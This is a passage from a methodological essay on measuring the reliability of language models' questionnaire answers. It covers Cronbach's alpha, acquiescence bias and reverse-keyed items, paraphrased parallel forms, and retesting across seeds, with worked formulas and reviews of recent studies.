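Personas can also affect particular moral values. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, one persona raised the models' average scores for loyalty and fairness. Such a persona would create covariance within those two subscales. The persona that lowered the scores on most foundations would also create covariance between items meant to measure different values.

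The defense therefore holds only for a limited claim, because alpha depends on how much the characters differ as well as on the model's skill. With 30 similar nurses instead of the varied personas in the table, v might fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and alpha from 0.857 to 0.375, even if the model played each nurse just as steadily. Reporting the remaining variance alongside alpha would let readers judge steadiness separately.

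A high alpha also does not show that the model plays a character correctly. A model could have a high alpha even if it consistently answered as a cruel person whenever the persona was a youth pastor.

### Showing all the items in one conversation

If the model instead answers the whole questionnaire in one response, random variation in its early answers can affect all the later ones. If the first answer happens to be a 5, the model may continue as somebody who cares a great deal, and if it is a 3, the later answers may be lower too.

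Suppose this adds a deviation with variance w that is the same for all the items in a run. It enters the formula in the same place as v:

$$\alpha = \frac{k(v+w)}{k(v+w)+s}$$

For one model under one prompt, v is zero, but if w is 0.25 and s is 0.5, the six Care items still have an alpha of 0.75. The reliability is zero, as it is for any single model. The errors on the six items are correlated, which violates the second assumption behind alpha.

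A mood that lasts through one sitting raises alpha for human respondents in the same way, and for both people and models the result describes only that occasion. Earlier answers can also lower alpha. A model that followed several high answers with lower ones for balance would create negative covariance between items.

This complication affects the contrast between 0.24 and 0.86 that Kocielnik and colleagues found for Extraversion, because their models answered all 44 items in one block. The 27 settings combined three temperatures, three seeds and three general instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant." None of these seems likely to make a model much more or less extraverted, so if the models had answered each item separately, with independent draws, alpha across the settings should have been low for most of them. With all the items in one block, the median alpha for Extraversion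 was 0.70, and the averages for the other four traits were between 0.61 and 0.72. With personas, those four averages were between 0.79 and 0.83, so the contrast was much smaller for those traits than for Extraversion.

Guttman's lower bound can help check where the covariance came from. If errors on different items are uncorrelated, alpha cannot exceed the correlation between two independent administrations under the same conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the questionnaire in conversations that later included a behavioral task, and correlated the two sets of questionnaire scores for matching settings or personas. For Extraversion, the correlation was 0.02 across settings and 0.33 across personas. For Conscientiousness, it was 0.06 across personas, although the average alpha was 0.82.

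These figures are averages over models, and the change in the conversation may have altered some answers, but gaps this large suggest that much of the covariance arose within individual responses and did not recur in the next. For openness, however, the correlation across personas was 0.61 and the average alpha was 0.80, so the personas do seem to have created fairly stable differences in that trait.

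The differences in Extraversion scores were also small. In the conversations that included a task, their standard deviation averaged 0.19 points across personas and 0.15 across settings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The imaginary personas in the Care table had a standard deviation of about 0.71 in their true averages, so their alpha of 0.857 is only superficially similar to the 0.86 for Extraversion. A high alpha may come from large differences between personas, or from tiny differences combined with answers that are very consistent within each response.

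### Lower variance and the synthetic respondents

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested how well 37 models could stand in for real survey respondents. The models received profiles of Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and role, and answered 68 questions about the employees' work. In the main experiment, the model answered all the questions for one employee in a single call. Among the real employees, alpha for the 18-item scale of attitudes to change was 0.92.

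The paper argues that models can have an alpha above the human value because their answers are too coherent, and it lists answers confined to a narrow range as a form of this problem. But a narrower range is a separate explanation, and it cannot raise alpha by itself. If every difference between respondents shrinks by a third, including the random ones, all the variances and covariances shrink by a common factor, so the ratio in the formula stays the same and alpha does not change.

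The effect of lower variance on alpha depends on which part of the variance shrinks. In the Norwegian Care data, v is 0.30, s is 1.12 and alpha is 0.62. Halving both variances would leave alpha at 0.62. Halving only s, so that each respondent answers more consistently, would raise it to 0.76. Halving only v, so that the respondents become more alike, would lower it to 0.45.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found less variation within the models' questionnaires than within real employees'. The standard deviation of a single respondent's answers averaged 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the employees. Lower variation could raise alpha if it reflects fewer inconsistent answers while the differences between respondents remain. But part of the variation within a questionnaire arises because everyone gives some items higher answers than others, and alpha ignores those differences.

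In their pilot runs, several models tended to choose the middle of the scale until the researchers told them to use the full range and not to give socially desirable answers. According to the paper, the mid-scale answers had reduced both the standard deviations and the correlations between items. The formula implies that such answers would lower alpha. If a model's alpha is above the human value, excess coherence is therefore still a plausible explanation, especially when the model answers all 68 items in one call, but a narrow range of answers is not.

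## High alpha produced by a tendency to pick one end of the scale

Unlike a narrow range of answers, a preference for one end of the scale can raise alpha if it is stronger in some models than in others. Suppose one model tends to answer 4 or 5 whatever the item is about, and another tends to answer 1 or 2. The first model scores higher on every item, so the items covary across the two models, and that covariance counts as consistency in alpha.

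Psychologists call such a tendency a response bias. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, a readiness to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in surveys is around 10 percent. To detect it, questionnaire designers word some items so that agreement indicates a low level of the trait. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Someone who strongly agrees with both is probably not responding to the content of the items. Before adding up the score, the researcher recodes the reverse-keyed answers, so on a 1-to-5 scale a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2.

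### Trait, bias and noise

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of model i to item j as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the model's level of the trait, b is its response bias, and ε is noise specific to that one answer. The key k is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. With a midpoint of 3, a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5, the model's expected answer is 4.5 to a forward-keyed item and 2.5 to a reverse-keyed one. Recoding turns the 2.5 into 3.5. So the bias raises the score on the forward-keyed item by half a point and lowers the score on the reverse-keyed item by the same amount.

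If trait, bias and noise are independent of each other, the covariance of two items after recoding depends on their keys:

$$\text{same key: } \sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2 \qquad\qquad \text{opposite keys: } \sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$$

Trait variance increases the covariance between every pair of items. Bias variance increases it when both items are keyed in the same direction and decreases it when they are keyed in opposite directions.

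Take ten items and a group of models that do not differ in the trait at all. The bias variance is 0.6 and the noise variance 0.4, so each item has a variance of 1. If all ten items are forward-keyed, each of the 45 pairs has a covariance of 0.6 and counts twice in the variance of the total, which is 10 + 54 = 64. The formula for alpha then gives

$$\alpha = \frac{10}{9}\left(1 - \frac{10}{64}\right) = 0.94$$

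If five of the items are reverse-keyed, 20 pairs have a covariance of 0.6 and 25 have a covariance of −0.6. The variance of the total falls to 10 − 6 = 4, and

$$\alpha = \frac{10}{9}\left(1 - \frac{10}{4}\right) = -1.67$$

One reverse-keyed item would lower alpha only to 0.85, but three would lower it to 0.29. If the variance of 0.6 came from the trait instead of the bias, alpha would be 0.94 however many items were reverse-keyed.

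If the noise is random, the alpha of 0.94 is exactly the reliability of the all-forward test, because the models' true scores differ and a second administration would rank them in nearly the same order. The true scores differ only because some models favor high numbers more than others. In the balanced test these preferences cancel out, so every model has the same true score and the reliability is zero. Alpha falls below zero because it is based on the assumption that the difference between two models is the same on every item, and here that difference changes sign between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

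### Earlier evidence of agree bias

Sühr and colleagues measured the bias of individual models in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that more than a million people had answered online. They calculated each respondent's "agree bias" by subtracting the average recoded answer to the reverse-keyed items from the average answer to the forward-keyed items. A program that always chose 5 on the 1-to-5 scale would have an agree bias of 4.

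People's agree bias averaged close to zero. GPT-4's was 0.6, which was higher than that of 89 percent of people but not extraordinary. The other two models had an agree bias of 1.5, well outside the usual human range. Agree bias is twice the b in the equation above, so GPT-4 was shifting its answers by about 0.3 points and the other two models by about 0.75.

The calculation works only if the researcher first recodes the reverse-keyed answers, because subtracting the raw averages cancels the bias and leaves the trait. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects this mistake in an audit of models as survey respondents, which had used recoded answers for humans but raw answers for models. After the correction, the estimated shift toward agreement for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.21. Using raw answers would also make alpha useless as a test, since the balanced scale in the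 example would have an alpha of 0.94 when only the bias varies.

### Forward and reversed items in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues treated 56 models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary, as individual respondents. Each model answered every item in a fresh context at a temperature of zero. The researchers used 29 instruments, each a scale or task meant to measure one thing. Five were the Big Five scales of the 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had also used. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, some through choices between lotteries. In the lotteries, the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a problem in which the risky option is labeled A instead of B. A model that prefers B regardless of what it offers will look risk-seeking in one problem and risk-averse in the other.

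For the Big Five scales, the researchers correlated each respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items with their average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items. The covariance of these two averages is the bias variance minus the trait variance, so the correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

The correlations for the five traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. Five models each gave the same answer to all 300 items, but excluding them only lowered the models' correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74.

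With this many items per scale the noise nearly averages out, and the correlation ρ gives the share of the remaining variance that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The share was between 81 and 90 percent for the models and between 9 and 16 percent for people. These percentages describe differences between respondents, so a group of equally conscientious models could have a high share even if each model answered sensibly. But the models' estimated trait levels were also close to the midpoint of the scale on all five traits, which would be odd for a uniformly conscientious group.

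In the models' answers to the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average inter-item correlation. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average inter-item correlation was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average inter-item correlation was near zero and alpha turned negative, down to −0.52 for one behavioral task. For people, the corresponding correlation across instruments was only −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on the forward-keyed instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones.

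Models could produce the same pattern without preferring one end of the scale if they misread reverse-keyed items, many of which contain a "not". To check this, Meyer and colleagues recalculated the Big Five correlations using only reverse-keyed items without negation, and the correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. An impulsivity questionnaire in the set has an explicit negation in only one of its 30 items.

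The researchers also varied how they presented the questions to the open models and collected the answers. The models saw each item alone or after the preceding ones, with the answer options in the usual or the opposite order. The researchers either let the model write an answer or read its probabilities. In some conditions, the earlier answers in the context came from real people. The correlation with the proportion of reverse-keyed items stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, and it was similar for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

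The result for option order is less informative than the others. If a model prefers the last option and the researcher reverses the order of the options for every item, the model will favor the other end of the scale, but its preference will still affect forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alike. Researchers therefore cannot use this check to distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for agreeing.

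### How far the finding extends

The panel consists mostly of open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the proprietary models took part only in the basic condition. Size made little difference among the open models. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare an average bias of 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones with 0.09 for people, but they calculated the figure for people after averaging everyone's answers, which cancels out opposite biases. The comparison with the median person is therefore fairer, and it suggests that the most capable models are much closer to people than the 81 to 90 percent for the whole panel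 implies.

Other open models also differ from one another. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a test in which 16 models judged whether an action was wise and then answered reversed versions, such as whether it was a mistake. Five models, including three Gemma models, said yes to 19 to 36 percent of the original questions and 75 to 90 percent of the reversed ones, so they kept their cautious stance. Three Qwen models and a GLM model switched sides under every reversed wording. A single percentage for a whole group of models can therefore hide some that follow the content quite well.

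Running the models at temperature zero may also have made the bias look larger. Suppose a model's most likely answer to both a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item is 4, but its sampled answers would average 4.1 and 3.3. At temperature zero it answers 4 twice, which implies a bias of 1 and a trait level at the midpoint. The averages imply a bias of 0.7 and a trait level 0.4 points above the midpoint. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sampling would change much, given how large the effects are. That is plausible for the panel as a whole, but less certain for the models with the smallest biases.

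Bias also cannot explain every high alpha. Flan-PaLM 62B, playing 50 characters, had coefficients in the 0.90s on the same 300-item questionnaire, where at least 24 of the 60 items for each trait are keyed in each direction. Under the trait-and-bias model, bias alone could not raise alpha above 0.59 on such a scale, even without noise. Flan-PaLM must therefore have responded to the content of the items when it played those characters. Meyer and colleagues studied models only in their default state, without personas.

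A stable bias is arguably as real a property of a model as any trait. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within one questionnaire, though less so between questionnaires and behavioral tasks. A company that uses a model to grade essays from 1 to 5 would want to know if it favors high numbers. But if an all-forward neuroticism scale mainly measures this bias, its score is mislabeled, because it provides little information about neuroticism. A researcher could raise or lower a model's score simply by choosing items with one key or the other.

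The cause of the bias is unclear. Sühr and colleagues suspected that it comes from training on human feedback, since people may prefer models that agree with them. Meyer and colleagues object that this should push all models toward agreement, but some of the models they tested favored the low end of the scale.

Models also differ in ways that depend on content. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how arousing or how masculine they are, five times each. After separating out each model's general tendency to rate high or low, they found that on average 16.9 percent of the variance came from a model's own stable reactions to particular words. These reactions count as error in alpha, so alpha can be high for models that differ only in their rating habits and low for models with distinct and stable opinions.

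### Alpha for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

No answer in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* needs recoding, according to its scoring instructions (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), so the questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) needed a factor that raises the answers to all 30 items to describe several large human samples well. Because all the items are keyed in the same direction, they could not tell whether this factor reflects stronger moral concern in general or acquiescence.

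The same ambiguity affects alpha for the Care subscale across models. In the table, trait and bias together are assumed to contribute a variance of 0.6 to each item, and noise 0.4. The last column is for a hypothetical version of the subscale in which three of the six items are reverse-keyed.

| Bias as a share of the 0.6 | Alpha with six forward-keyed items | Alpha with three reversed |
|---|---|---|
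| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 85% | 0.90 | −0.08 |
| 100% | 0.90 | −1.80 |

Researchers who use the existing questionnaire see only the middle column. From an alpha of 0.90, they can tell that the models keep roughly the same order from item to item, but not whether that order reflects care or a tendency to pick high numbers. That alpha would be well above human values, such as the 0.66 that *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports for Care among Americans and Indians. Meyer and colleagues also found higher alphas for models than for people on forward-keyed instruments, so the higher value is not a reason to trust the scale more.

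Meyer and colleagues did not test moral questionnaires, so the share of bias in this questionnaire is unknown. Kriegmair and Wulff give some reason for concern, because models differed substantially in their general rating level when they rated how strongly they related words to morality. Jung and colleagues give a hint in the other direction, because Fairness and hostile sexism had a correlation of −0.37 across their 17 models. If most items on both scales are forward-keyed, a preference for high numbers would make that correlation positive. But with 17 models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

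The questionnaire includes two unscored items, meant to catch inattentive people, that can also serve as a rough check for this tendency. One asks how relevant it is to right and wrong "whether or not someone was good at math", and a model that picks high numbers regardless of content will rate this as relevant. The other states that it is better to do good than to do bad. Agreement is the expected answer, so this item can reveal only a preference for the low end. Two items are enough to detect a model that answers 4 to everything, but not a shift of half a point.

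Researchers can also compare scores on the five moral foundations. American liberals tend to score higher than conservatives on Care and Fairness and much lower on the other three. If all five scores instead rise and fall together across models, a tendency to pick one end of the scale is a likely reason, although a general difference in moral concern would produce the same pattern.

Meyer and colleagues suggest another method, which nobody has tested yet. It reverses the answer scale for only half of the items, so in three of the Care items, 5 would stand for the lowest answer instead of the highest. A preference for the number 5 would cancel out in the total, but a preference for agreeing would remain because the model could still choose "agree" under its new number.

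Separating that preference from the trait requires new statements. "It can sometimes be right to kill a human being" would reverse one of the agreement items. The relevance items are harder to reverse because they name a consideration instead of making a claim. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) simplified these items into plain statements for older language models, which made many of them reverse-keyed. It found that the models also gave negative scores to other statements that should have met with some agreement, apparently because these contained strongly negative words. The wording of a reversed item can thus affect the answers, and researchers would have to check for that before using the item to test alpha.

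## Paraphrased questionnaires as parallel forms

A paraphrase, unlike a reversed item, should keep the meaning of a question. Researchers often give a model a questionnaire and a paraphrased version of it, and treat the two as parallel forms. Lin (2026), for instance, uses the term in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* for prompts that differ in wording but have the same meaning.

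Test theory also requires that every respondent have the same true score on both forms and that the errors have the same variance on both. If the errors are purely random, both forms then have the same correlation with any outside criterion, such as a measure of behavior. Under these conditions the correlation between the forms equals the reliability, as it did for the two vocabulary tests that Ana and Ben took.

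### Testing the conditions on a model

Testers can compare a model's true scores on two wordings by running each wording many times and comparing the averages, which they cannot do with a person. In the earlier example, a single run of the Care subscale had a standard error of 1.47 points. After 400 runs of each wording, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.1, so a true difference of half a point would be obvious.

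With that many runs, almost any two wordings will differ detectably, so researchers have to decide beforehand which differences are small enough to ignore. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) does this with human respondents. It divides a 57-item questionnaire into three blocks that serve as parallel forms and allows their average scores to differ by up to 0.5 points. In a sample of 100 people, all 24 comparisons stayed within that margin. But group averages can agree even if half the people score higher on one form and half score lower. For individuals, agreement between single blocks ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, on a coefficient that falls when either the averages or the rankings differ. With language models, a researcher can apply the margin to each model separately.

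The same runs show whether the error variances are equal. In the earlier example, a model's answers to an item averaged 4.2, with a variance of 0.36. Suppose it answers a paraphrase with 4 80% of the time and with 5 the other 20%. The average is again 4.2, but the variance is 0.16. The true scores are equal, but the items are not parallel, because a single answer to the paraphrase is more precise than a single answer to the original.

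Equal correlations between each form and an outside criterion are the hardest to establish. Establishing them requires a measure of behavior and a large group of models, and extra runs cannot make up for having only a few models.

Forms can clearly fail the first condition and still appear to agree. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a political test with 62 statements, and sent each statement separately. They made a paraphrased version by machine-translating the statements into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 in English. For each model, they correlated the average answers to the two English versions across the statements, and the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.95. Even so, four of the five models moved to the right on the economic axis, by 0.9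 to 2.5 points. In the original wording, all five models were within 1.4 points of each other. (The two versions ran in separate sessions, so something other than the wording may have contributed to the shift.)

A correlation does not change if every answer moves by the same amount. The correlations in this study are also calculated across statements within one model, so they show only that the model still agreed with some statements more than others. A reliability coefficient would have to be calculated across models.

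Even the last words of a prompt can shift true scores. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, replacing "Answer:" with "My answer is:" or a similar ending changed the models' average scores on the moral foundations. For one model, NorMistral, authority and loyalty kept their ranks among the five foundations, while care and purity each moved by about one place.

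### New words and new content

"Taking a human life is always morally wrong" is a paraphrase of "It can never be right to kill a human being." If a model's score stays the same when the six Care items are paraphrased like this, it does not depend on their exact wording, but it may still depend on the topics they cover. Testing this requires new items about care on other topics, such as whether doctors should relieve the pain of patients they cannot cure.

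In human testing, parallel forms usually contain different items, like Ana and Ben's two vocabulary tests. McDonald (2003) gives a theoretical reason for this in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*: a whole domain of possible items defines an attribute, and any questionnaire contains only some of those items.

The two kinds of form can give quite different correlations. Suppose models differ in their answers to each Care item for four independent reasons, with these invented variances:

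| Source of the differences | Variance per item | Returns in a paraphrase | Returns in new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concern with care | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Views on the item's own subject, such as killing | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Reactions to the exact wording | 0.1 | no | no |
| Random sampling | 0.2 | no | no |

General concern raises or lowers all six answers together, so in the total it counts six times as much as the other sources, as v did in the formula for alpha. The correlations between the totals of two forms are then

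$$r_{\text{paraphrase}} = \frac{0.6+0.3}{0.6+0.3+0.1+0.2} = 0.75 \qquad r_{\text{new items}} = \frac{0.6}{1.2} = 0.50$$

Averaging over very many runs removes the sampling variance and raises the two correlations to 0.90 and 0.60. The 0.90 correctly estimates how well the models would keep their order if somebody reworded these six items. It overestimates how well they would keep their order on six other items about care, because it counts a model's particular views on killing or animals as true variance. Alpha for a single run is also 0.50 because, like the lower correlation, it counts these views as error.

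The gap disappears if models do not differ in their views on particular subjects. But if all the items are forward-keyed, neither kind of form can distinguish general concern from a preference for high numbers.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of form in 41 models, which answered each item in a fresh context. The questionnaire has two scales of 24 items. Scale A covers distress and other experiences that chatbots tend to deny, and scale B covers warmth, meaning and similar experiences that they tend to claim. Each original item has a paraphrase and a new item about the same facet. For example, "Unable to relax" is paraphrased as "I find it hard to relax", and the new item is "My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong".

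Across the three forms, the average correlation was 0.84 for the same scale and 0.27 for different scales. Because the 0.27 is so low, a general tendency to agree probably doesn't explain most of the 0.84. The 0.84 covers both paraphrases and new items, but the researchers also correlated each form with scores from a pool of 1,308 older items. For scale B, the correlation was 0.90 with the original items, 0.90 with the paraphrases and 0.79 with the new items, so it fell only when the content changed. But for scale A, the correlations were 0.94, 0.89 and 0.90, so the small drop came with the paraphrases, which also used a different answer scale, and the new items brought no further drop.

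These scales held up fairly well with new content, but they are four times as long as the Care subscale. If two forms with 24 new items each correlated at 0.84, forms with six new items each would correlate at about 0.57.

Statistics for single items were much less stable. For each item, Plisiecki and colleagues computed how much more the models differ when they answer as themselves than when they imitate a human. These values correlated with those from eight months earlier at 0.54 for the original items, 0.39 for the paraphrases, and 0.11 for the new items.

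### The share of unchanged answers

Most studies of paraphrased questionnaires report how many answers stay the same, rather than correlating scores. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, did this with 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 questionnaires. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left only 60 percent of answers unchanged on average. When they swapped the order of "yes" and "no", most models kept more than 70 percent of their answers. When they negated the questions, so that a consistent model should give the opposite answer, 10 of 15 models did no better or barely better than chance.

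Shu and colleagues noticed that when the order of the options changes, a model can score well on their measure just by always answering yes. Similarly, if a model answers 4 to every item of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 100 percent of its answers stay the same under any paraphrase. If every model in a group does this, their scores have no variance and reliability is undefined. Conversely, if a paraphrase raises every model's answer to every item by one point, no answer stays the same, but the correlation between the two forms is 1.

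Between these extremes, the percentage says little about reliability unless one knows how much the respondents differ. Suppose 63 percent of answers to the six Care items stay the same, and the rest move up or down by one point at random. The difference between the two totals then has a variance of 6 × 0.37, or about 2.2. If the totals on both forms have equal variance V across respondents, the correlation between the forms is

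$$r = 1 - \frac{2.2}{2V}$$

This correlation is 0.94 among models whose scores vary as much as the Norwegian respondents' scores did (a variance of 17.6), but 0.45 among models whose scores have a variance of 2.

The percentage also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model whose answers averaged 4.2 with a variance of 0.36 gives the same answer twice only 46 percent of the time, even when the wording stays the same. This rises to 65 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and to 100 percent at zero.

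*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that a questionnaire's correlation with a criterion, such as behavior, cannot exceed the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Putting 0.63 into this rule gives a limit of 0.79, but that limit is meaningless if 0.63 is a share of unchanged answers rather than a reliability coefficient.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, used another substitute for reliability. They gave the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5 and three other models, each under 2,500 combinations of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two orders of the options. GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across these combinations, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 across different people. Huang and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire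 is satisfactorily reliable for this model.

The first set of figures describes one model's error, and the second describes differences between people. If language models' scores varied as much as people's do, an error of 0.3 would imply a reliability of about 0.8 for openness. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3, the reliability would be 0.5. The study does show that GPT-3.5's scores were fairly steady. It compared all the settings that shared one feature, such as a language, with all the others, and only 7 of 135 average scores differed by more than 0.15 points.

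### Rewording, reversal and punctuation in 17 models

Before they compared test scores with behavior, Jung and colleagues checked how stable the answers of their 17 models were on three tests: one of sexism, one of racism and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They had GPT-5 rephrase every item, and two researchers then edited the results by hand. In two further versions they reversed the order of the answer options or changed the colon at the end of the prompt to a question mark. Like Shu and colleagues, they measured the share of unchanged answers. For the moral test, the shares were:

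| What changed | Lowest model | Average of 17 models | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Wording of the items | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Order of the options | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

On average, about 11 of the 30 answers changed when the items were reworded. Some of these changes are random, because the models ran at their default temperatures. The punctuation row gives a rough idea of how many, since a question mark should hardly affect the answers. For most models, rewording changed far more answers than punctuation did, so the wording itself had an effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. It kept 67 percent of its answers after the punctuation change and 62 percent after the rewording, so most of its apparent sensitivity to wording may be random variation. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, showed a similar pattern, keeping 61 and 62 percent. Comparing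 two runs of the original wording would separate random variation from the effect of wording more cleanly.

Some answers should also change. In the original questionnaire, justice is "the most important requirement for a society", while in the new version it is essential for a good society. A model can reject the first statement and accept the second without contradicting itself.

Jung and colleagues therefore recruited 150 people to answer both versions, and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. They accepted a model's consistency unless it was an outlier compared with the human values. Nearly all models passed, and the failures they describe were on the racism test. This baseline is valuable because it shows how much the new wording changes people's answers. But the threshold is lenient. If the middle half of the people kept between 50 and 70 percent of their answers, a model would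 fail only by keeping fewer than 20 percent. However, people answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the human standard too strict.

The comparison with people still does not produce a reliability coefficient. One could compute a parallel-forms coefficient from the same data by averaging each model's Care scores over the five runs of each version, then correlating the two sets of averages across the 17 models. The result would be imprecise, because with 17 models an observed correlation of 0.80 is compatible with true values from about 0.52 to 0.93. But it would at least show whether the models keep their order when the wording changes.

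### Reversed answer options

Reversing the order of the options changed more answers than rewording the items did, although the items themselves stayed the same. Jung and colleagues regard this as low reliability. They cite studies in which option order made little difference to people, and conclude that nearly all of a model's answers should stay the same when the options are reversed. *From Prompts to Constructs* likewise counts prompts with changed option labels and response formats as equivalent versions.

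One could object that reading an unusual scale is a separate skill, so a reversed scale tests something other than moral values. Some of Huang and colleagues' results support this. Of GPT-3.5's 2,500 sets of scores, 77 lay far from the rest, and nearly all of these came from prompts in Arabic or Chinese with numbered options in descending order. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble connecting the numbers with their meanings. This seems more plausible than a change in the model's personality when 1 means "strongly agree".

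The two studies also differed in what they reversed. Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept each number with its label, so 5 still meant strong agreement but came first in the list, whereas Huang and colleagues reversed the meanings of the numbers. A model that always answers 4 would pass Jung's test perfectly and fail Huang's, while a model that always picks the last option would fail both. On the racism test, Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers when the punctuation changed and none when the order was reversed, as we would expect if it chose by position.

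Whether to count a reversed scale as another form depends on why the answers change. A preference for the last option is not a moral value, so it belongs in the error, and averaging over both orders largely cancels it. If a model instead misunderstands the reversed scale, it rejects the statements it accepted before and vice versa. Averaging would then put every answer near the midpoint and hide the misunderstanding. The questionnaire's unscored statement that it is better to do good than to do bad can help detect this, because a model that agrees with it in one order and disagrees in the other has probably misread the scale. In that case the reversed version is a different task for that model, and its score should not enter the average.

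### Near-duplicate items and the attenuation paradox

Language models make it easy to write paraphrases, which a researcher might use to lengthen a questionnaire. This can raise alpha while making the questionnaire a worse measure of the trait.

Take the invented variances from the table again, and replace the six different Care items with six paraphrases of the item about killing. All six now share a model's view on killing as well as its general concern, so the shared variance per item rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and only 0.3 remains for wording and sampling. Alpha rises from 0.50 to

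$$\alpha = \frac{6 \times 0.4}{6 \times 0.4 + 0.3} = 0.89$$

But general concern with care now accounts for 22 percent of the variance of the total, down from 50 percent, so the correlation between the two falls from 0.71 to 0.47.

The psychologist Jane Loevinger discussed this kind of conflict in 1954 as the "attenuation paradox". According to *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Gulliksen discovered in 1945 that a more reliable test can have lower correlations with other measures. This is paradoxical because random error attenuates, or lowers, those correlations, and a more reliable test has less of it. In the classic case, a test has ten equally difficult questions with right and wrong answers, and the questions are so similar that everybody gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The test is perfectly consistent but can only divide people into two groups.

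Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation coefficient is unsuitable here because it captures only straight-line relationships. With a coefficient that allows for curves, he still found the paradox, but under a narrower range of conditions. His objection does not remove the problem in the Care example, where all the relationships are straight lines. The more consistent questionnaire in that example has a different true score. It measures attitudes to killing very reliably, but they are only loosely related to care in general.

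A milder version can arise by accident when someone rewrites a questionnaire. The original Loyalty subscale has one item on whether someone betrayed their group and another on whether someone showed a lack of loyalty. Jung and colleagues reworded these as whether someone "was disloyal to their group" and whether someone "acted disloyally". The reworded items are closer in meaning than the originals, so alpha could rise even though the subscale covers slightly less. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced this risk by dividing each scale's 24 items among several facets, such as warmth, meaning and absorption, with a set number for each.

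## Retesting across seeds, temperatures and sessions

A researcher can also keep the wording the same and give the questionnaire again. With people, the main choice is how long to wait. With a language model, the researcher can use a new random seed, change the temperature or retest on a later day. A new seed gives another draw from the same probabilities, while a new temperature changes the probabilities. Retesting on a later day makes no difference unless the company running the model has changed something since the first test.

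Lin makes a similar distinction, using "retest reliability" for consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings. Lin treats stability across temperatures and model versions as a separate property with no parallel in classical test theory.

### How many runs to average

When only the seed changes, the differences between runs are sampling noise, and averaging reduces them. Let V be the variance of the models' true scores and s the sampling variance of a single run, so that the reliability of a single run is r = V/(V + s). Averaging n runs divides s by n, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

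$$r_n = \frac{V}{V + s/n} = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

If a single run has a reliability of 0.40, the average of ten runs has a reliability of 4/4.6, or 0.87. Five runs, the number Jung and colleagues used, would give 0.77, and 100 would give 0.985. Reaching 0.90 takes 14 runs.

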